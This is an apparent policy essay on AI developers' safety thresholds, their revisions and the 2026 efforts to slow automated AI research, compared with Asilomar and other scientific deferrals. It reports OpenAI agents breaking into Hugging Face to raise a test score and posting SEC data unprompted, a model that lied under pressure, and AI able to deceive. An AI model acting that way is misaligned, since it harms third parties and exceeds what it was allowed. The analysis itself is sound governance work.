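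The pause was *redefined*, by the test applied to the scientific cases. Anthropic made the change openly and before it had declared any of the higher thresholds crossed, but it did so because the old terms were burdensome, hard to meet and bad for its own judgment. Karnofsky says the revision was not a response to a higher risk from current models, and Anthropic did not claim to have found a lower risk. His lessons about policy design may be sound, but only evidence about the danger counts under the test.

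### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other companies had made their promises conditional earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the risks had changed and announced the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company has a clause like this, one developer with weak safeguards can give all the others a reason to weaken theirs.

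xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set an unusually exact threshold. In August 2025 it announced that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things it does not believe. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

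The threshold was clear, and the model's 71.9 exceeded the limit of 50. Nobody outside the company could enforce the limit, and xAI decided that the model was an exception only after it had the result. The outcome is *redefined*. xAI's justification is also weak, because people often let coding models act with little supervision, and a dishonest model could do more damage there than in a chat.

Gallagher describes two less clear cases from February 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with a "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics including Mowshowitz said that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way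 to test for that ability, which on its reading would determine whether the safeguards applied. This also looks like redefinition, though OpenAI would say it was only explaining what it had always meant.

Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update made a model materially better. Its improved Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to its existing evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had also run further tests and found the new version safe. If so, the company may have made its decision properly, but it published nothing that would let outsiders check.

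The law does little yet to enforce these promises. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic met this requirement with a document that is separate from its voluntary policy and less detailed. Gallagher says this document describes levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The company can therefore revise its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

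### Weapons thresholds and releases in 2026

Anthropic has a second weapons threshold, for AI that helps experts develop new chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026 it defined this as significantly helping groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May it raised the level of help required, so a model would now have to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design such a weapon. It also lowered the level of damage required to comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

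The rewording soon mattered. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced groups. That sounds close to the February definition, although Anthropic did not say that the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

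Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. The threshold has no outcome until Anthropic declares that a model has crossed it. If a model has already met the February definition and Anthropic takes no further action because of the May one, the right label would be *redefined*.

There is no clear case in 2026 of a developer stopping a release because a model had crossed one of its own thresholds and the safeguards were not ready, though some releases were restricted in other ways. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to "a vetted few". Fable 5 has filters against help with biological weapons, which the first weapons threshold requires. It also filters hacking, although version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentions cyber operations.

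Companies can therefore act on a danger without a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz now expects a company to act as if a model had crossed a threshold if the model is obviously dangerous, and to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The resulting decisions might be sensible, but outsiders would have to trust the company's judgment at the time, which the thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

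Anthropic also disclosed in its IPO prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Training can be delayed for many reasons, so the delay alone is not evidence that a threshold worked.

### The automated-research threshold arrives

The July 2026 version of the policy explains what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

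In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped research up a great deal but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down by as much. Its reason was that the threshold was supposed to detect self-reinforcing progress. That reasoning is defensible, but the decision excludes a situation in which AI is already doing much of the work and the pace of research could jump once the shortage ends.

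METR reviewed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. METR had seen data that the public could not, but it is not a complete outsider, because it helped Karnofsky develop the idea of these policies in 2023.

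On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this, as quoted by Zinner, on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the July wording allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects. This is a strength of the wording, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it occurred.

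The declaration supports Karnofsky's view that people will report a crossing more readily if it does not force them to stop. It also supports his critics, because Anthropic did not announce a pause. Its policy now calls for a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, or if all competitors that will soon have one can make a strong case that their models are safe. Neither situation looks likely, given that Karnofsky wrote in February that some companies were not far behind the leaders and would treat a pause as an opportunity.

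Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one of the tasks in its own plan, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. It had compared the system's results with the combined results of the outsiders it pays to look for jailbreaks. This supports Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in November that the company had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

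The company also has a strong reason to continue, because crossing this threshold is close to being a commercial goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The outcome for automated research counts as *redefined*. In 2025 the question was whether Anthropic would stop if it reached this threshold without adequate safeguards. When it got there, its policy dealt mainly with what the company would build, monitor and publish while it continued. Outsiders cannot yet judge the declaration, because Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts behind it and has not said which future models it has in mind.

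## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, its policy no longer required a pause. But since the summer, people across the industry had been citing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a reason to slow down. In the full form of this process, each model would build its successor without human help.

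### From a request for tools to a call for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that once AI research is automated, capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

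The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing AI development, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would show that it was time to.

In an accident that month, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety work by mid-August.

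On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

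He also said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying the risks on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

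This is the familiar argument for waiting until a danger is concrete, and it is a good one as far as the research goes. But the delay caused the problem that Collingridge predicted. By the time Amodei thought a slowdown was worthwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Dave Karpf, a critic who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

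The leaders of rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication, Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their support for a slowdown was a bid for rules that would favour them.

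Amodei's plan had three steps, only the first of which Anthropic could take by itself. For that step, the company promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Without China's cooperation, he wrote, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead.

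According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would let evaluators in too, and he thought the company could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

### A second halt at OpenAI

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Hours after the disclosure, the company paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

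Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day halt. That would put the start of the halt around 20 September, several days earlier than in Condon's account. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

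OpenAI stopped training both times, and at least the second halt led to specific new safeguards. But accidents caused the halts, and OpenAI had not set a threshold in advance. It judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and outsiders heard about the second restart only after three weeks of renewed training.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei (2026) went further in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law to slow it. The law would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also limit how quickly a new model could help build the next one, and give the government a say in the overall pace of development.

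The proposed limit on self-improvement is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A "qualified agency" could make the wait much longer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this proposal and a passage in which Amodei says the government should be able to block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

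Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's reasoning that even this wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. The wait also gives researchers some time to study the new model first.

Anthropic separately delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the work again if necessary. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

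OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

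| Measure | What triggers it | Who judges | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second halt | Agents misbehaving on government websites | OpenAI | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Alignment and security below the standard Anthropic wants | Anthropic | January 2027, or later if Anthropic needs more time |
| Anthropic's wait | The end of training for a model that "advances the frontier" | Anthropic | After 14 days |
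| Proposed legal wait | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | A government agency could lengthen it | After 60 to 90 days, unless lengthened |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | AI reaching an agreed level of ability relative to people | AI companies, under shared standards | The limits rise as confidence in safety and human abilities grow |

The waiting periods have an advantage over Anthropic's old thresholds because they make stopping the default for a short time, without anyone first having to prove that a model is dangerous. But Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, so it could start using the model on day 15 even if its researchers were still worried. Under the legal version, an agency could intervene at that point, which is probably a more important difference than the extra weeks.

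OpenAI's limits would be harder to apply. People and AI have different strengths, so companies would need to agree on a way to compare them before setting a limit. Altman and Brockman also intend the limits to rise as confidence in safety increases, so companies could easily raise a limit without new evidence about the risk.

### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimated how much these measures would delay the point when AI fully automates AI research and the point when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

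| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, for as long as AI progress is accelerating | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can erase a good part of one company's lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

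None of these figures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland supports the waiting periods but wants longer ones. His group would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, it would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Olle Häggström's simpler objection is that Amodei's proposal would slow AI development very little. In September he had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the second figure to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would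 total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter if researchers kept working with the previous model during each wait.

### What could serve as a trigger

A law to slow automated research would need a way to measure how much research is automated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that recent improvements in the company's Gemini models were partly due to recursive self-improvement, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report (凤凰网, *AI巨头同日表态*, 2026).

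The 26 per cent is a rough figure, because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people could disagree about what counts as leading a piece of research. A company could also raise or lower its share by dividing the work differently. The speed of the change still matters for anyone designing a threshold, because an inspector who visited every six months could have found AI leading almost none of the research on one visit and a quarter of it on the next.

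The computing power used to train a model is much easier to count, but it may be the wrong measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that applied only above that number would not have covered them.

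Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which gives some support to a proposal from Lifland's group. The group wants to cap the total computing power that companies devote to research and development, not the amount used to train any one model. Inspectors could measure this without deciding how capable or dangerous a model is, so the cap would avoid Karnofsky's grey zone, though it might also stop harmless research. Amodei is more hopeful about blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That would bring back something like the old if-then commitment, with a government to enforce it.

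### What the US government did

The government had intervened before the employees published their statement. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

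Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the administration's framework is a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

This was the clearest case in 2026 of someone outside an AI company stopping a model. It shows that the government can act when it wants to, so a lack of power can't explain the absence of a decision about automated research. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what would lead officials to withdraw another model or approve its return. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

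The framework also applies too late to address recursive self-improvement. It gives officials access to a new model shortly before release, but a company can use the model for its own research long before then, or never release it.

President Trump has rejected a general slowdown. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Later that month he and six companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding version would mainly check how companies manage the risks, and the companies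 would still choose their own pace.

Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions after the November elections. So far, no federal law sets a waiting period.

### Two lawsuits

Companies that slow down together may break competition law. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under it, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

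On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the executives had not settled what they would do. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

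Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts consulted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to compare safety methods, but it seems less likely to protect an agreement on how fast to improve their products.

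The second suit seeks the opposite result, a block on further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own executives that the technology could threaten humanity.

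A court could give a binding answer, which no one else has done. But the judge would have to decide whether developing and selling these models is an unfair business practice, which is a much narrower question than whether AI should automate its own development. The companies now face two groups of plaintiffs, one objecting that they might slow down and the other that they haven't stopped.

### Decisions or statements

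AI companies have arguably started to make the decisions they used to postpone. OpenAI stopped training twice and put off its plan to sell shares in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic delayed a major model because its safeguards were not good enough, without waiting for an accident to force it to, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. It is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to Roger Dearnaley's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The companies lost money and time by taking these steps, and identifiable people made the decisions.

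Investors do not seem to have thought Anthropic's steps would be very costly. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the second essay. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. But shareholders who expected Anthropic to fall seriously behind would probably have sold.

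The larger weakness is that each company decides only for itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. If an evaluator reported that Anthropic had ignored its 14-day wait, no agency could enforce the wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race when it races to build superintelligence to set an example on safety.

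The July signatories seem to have understood this problem best. They asked for tools to slow the whole field because they did not expect companies to slow down much on their own, and five months later those tools still did not exist. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A government that slow could do little with a few weeks' warning.

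For the industry as a whole, the outcome so far is *eroded*. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it, and no public body decided that it should. The executives say rivalry keeps them from stopping. Full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, so governments could still decide about it beforehand. If Congress adopted Amodei's waiting period, the label would change to *redefined*, because legislators would have decided how quickly AI may improve itself but not whether it should.

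## How far the scientific cases apply to AI

When AI executives began calling for a slower pace in 2026, people looked to the biologists of 1975 for a precedent. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked on American public radio whether AI leaders could follow their example. He called the obstacle a collective action problem, because no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

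People disagree about what to learn from the example. The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar, described three rival accounts of the original meeting in his welcome address. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, lists them as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) follows the first account and cites recombinant DNA as proof that risky research can continue under careful controls. However, the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the controls worked.

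A comparison can still be useful when the technologies differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and concluded that such analogies can be used to warn against approaches that failed. The scientific cases can be used in the same way, to show which parts of a deferral tend to fail.

### Comparisons with Asilomar since 2015

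Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether early work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She found that in both fields the danger was new and hard to estimate, and a mistake might be too harmful to learn from. But many eminent biologists worried about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the efforts to reduce the risks of AI. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were mostly preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away.

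By both of Grace's measures, AI is now more like recombinant DNA in 1974 than it was when she wrote in 2015. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, and Amodei's warning in September was about the next 6 to 12 months.

AI researchers have also copied the format. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar and published 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. One principle is that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", but it doesn't specify when a developer should stop.

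The biologists had stopped work before they met to write rules. The institute wrote its rules first, and only in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its letter. Developers, including many who had signed, promptly ignored the request, according to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

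Blue and Hogan criticise the 2017 conference for leaving out prominent critics of the industry and for focusing on distant catastrophes instead of present harms such as surveillance and biased software. The criticism about distant catastrophes is weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company by themselves. Their complaint that people with a financial interest in AI ran the process has held up better. They quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach.

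The Asilomar name still has prestige. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published another set of principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, after more than 100 experts met there. The organisers adopted the principles themselves, much as Berg's committee had planned to do in 1975 before Brenner asked for a vote.

### What is different about AI

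Far more money depends on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on infrastructure in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). American investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings was 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter, about double its 2009 to 2024 average (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). In his account of the anniversary meeting, the historian Matthew Cobb argues that people have to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and he thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

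Most participants in the 1975 meeting did not know how closely financial interests were involved. Cobb describes how horrified Berg was to discover, a few weeks beforehand, that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out by the time of the meeting, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way of getting rich.

Commercial pressure can also help produce a decision, as it probably did with Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, which cost farming companies money for as long as it lasted. But AI developers keep working while the question is open, so the same pressure gives them a reason to leave it open.

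In 1975 "a very tiny number of people" worked with recombinant DNA, the biologist Michael Imperiale says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Kumar, in a comment on an online forum, contrasts this with today's huge and dispersed community of AI researchers. The difference matters less than it first appears, because few of those researchers have the chips and money to train a leading model. An agreement among a handful of companies could therefore cover most of the frontier for a while, though not for long, because rivals are often only months behind. Kumar also points out that the 1974 pause did nothing to stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

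No public funder can stop AI by withholding grants. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could require grantees to follow its guidelines, whereas AI companies rely on investors and customers. The closest precedent is IVF research, which private clinics continued for years without federal support. Still, the 1974 recombinant DNA pause held before NIH had made any rules, so funding can't fully explain its success.

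Governments do have some control over hardware. Vermeer argues that they can monitor and restrict physical things much more effectively than software or knowledge, and Klein describes a tight supply of AI chips and memory. A government that controls sales of scarce chips has some of the power NIH had, though mainly over companies that still need to buy more of them.

Outsiders also have more trouble seeing when an AI developer crosses a threshold. Genetic engineers handle cell cultures, animals or patients, often under strict laws, while an AI company can cross a threshold on its own computers. METR needed Anthropic's private figures to calculate how close the company was to its automated-research threshold in July. But with enough access, AI might be easier to inspect, because an evaluator can repeat a test on a stored model many times, while remaking a dangerous virus to check a result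 would be hard to justify.

AI also advances much faster than most reviews. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, the length of task AI models can reliably complete is doubling about every four months. It was roughly four minutes in March 2024 and later reached 12 hours. US officials took 14 months to write the 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, long enough for an elevenfold increase at that rate (2^(14/4) ≈ 11). In the 23 months between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines, the increase would be about 54-fold. Task length does not measure danger, and the trend may change. But if development continued during a review that slow, the reviewers would be judging models the company had already replaced.

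Some AI models are easier to recall than altered organisms. Brenner warned before the 1975 meeting that accidents with altered organisms are "self-replicating". A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But nobody can recall a model after someone has published or stolen its weights. Vermeer compares this to the US government's failed attempt to stop the spread of open-source encryption software. A model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

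Even a product that governments could withdraw may be hard to give up once people depend on it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* gives the example of the lie detector. American judges mostly kept its results out of court because scientists doubted its reliability. Employers liked it anyway, and a 1983 government report estimated that more than a million hiring tests a year took place outside the federal government.

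Vermeer predicted in 2024 that an AI moratorium would probably fail without agreement about the risks, but that an alarming incident might change the outcome. The break-in at Hugging Face partly tested this prediction. Rival executives then backed a slowdown, but no industry-wide pause followed. Vermeer also said that success might depend on a trusted organisation turning agreement into guidelines. The National Academy of Sciences and NIH did this for recombinant DNA, but no organisation has yet done it for the pace of AI.

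### What AI has in common with the scientific cases

Experts judge their own work in both the scientific cases and AI. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended the 1975 Asilomar conference, told Michigan Public that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society". Anthropic does the same when it writes its own thresholds, runs many of the tests and uses its own models to estimate how much of its research those models lead.

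The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy makes a complaint like Hurlbut's. She thinks a purely technical focus has damaged public trust in science (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*). An AI company could run excellent tests for weapons risks and still face this complaint from people who never wanted their jobs automated.

In both fields, people also have to judge whether a threshold has been reached. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading developers recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky, by contrast, felt pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were below the thresholds that might require a pause. Developers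 may interpret an unclear result more honestly when it would require them to add restrictions than when it would require them to pause.

Rivalry has been a reason to continue since at least 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted the credit. Journals later held back certain papers, but Soviet physicists noticed their absence, took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious prospect and pressed Moscow to act. The story appears in Issues in Science and Technology as a warning about secrecy. A public slowdown in AI would reveal less, since every major government already knows AI is valuable.

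AI companies have cited rivalry as the reason government must act first. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports the objection that the signatories of the July statement were asking Washington to stop work they could, in theory, stop themselves. The July statement was a request, like the appeals of 2025, rather than a promise, under the distinction Making Science Public draws between the two Asilomar meetings.

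### How to design an AI deferral that leads to a decision

The scientific cases suggest five features for a postponed decision about AI: an outside judge, a default of "stop", a deadline, criteria fixed beforehand and a rule for changing them. There is a serious objection to each.

An outside judge with the power to demand data and run its own tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Issues in Science and Technology concludes that self-policing by scientists has rarely, if ever, been enough. It cites the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which added a biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal rules. The city later became a centre of biotechnology.

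The strongest objection is that a powerful judge may abuse its position. After the Second World War, US officials used nuclear secrecy to silence critics, and often withheld information that accused scientists' lawyers needed. The government's unpublished criteria for withdrawing AI models in 2026 raise a similar concern. A judge could publish its reasons in most cases, but would have to keep some evidence about weapons secret.

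A "stop" default would require developers to wait until the judge approved each new model above a certain level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes much further and proposes an international halt, followed by a long moratorium that would permit more activities as people understood AI better. But the paper doesn't specify when a secure, monitored project could safely be exempted, so the moratorium could end up like the halt on chimera research, with nobody ready to say when it should end.

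Less careful developers might also evade the rule by moving abroad or working in secret. If responsible companies stop, these developers could still build the same dangerous model slightly later. This objection is strongest where inspectors cannot find the computers, and weaker while advanced AI needs large numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors can count.

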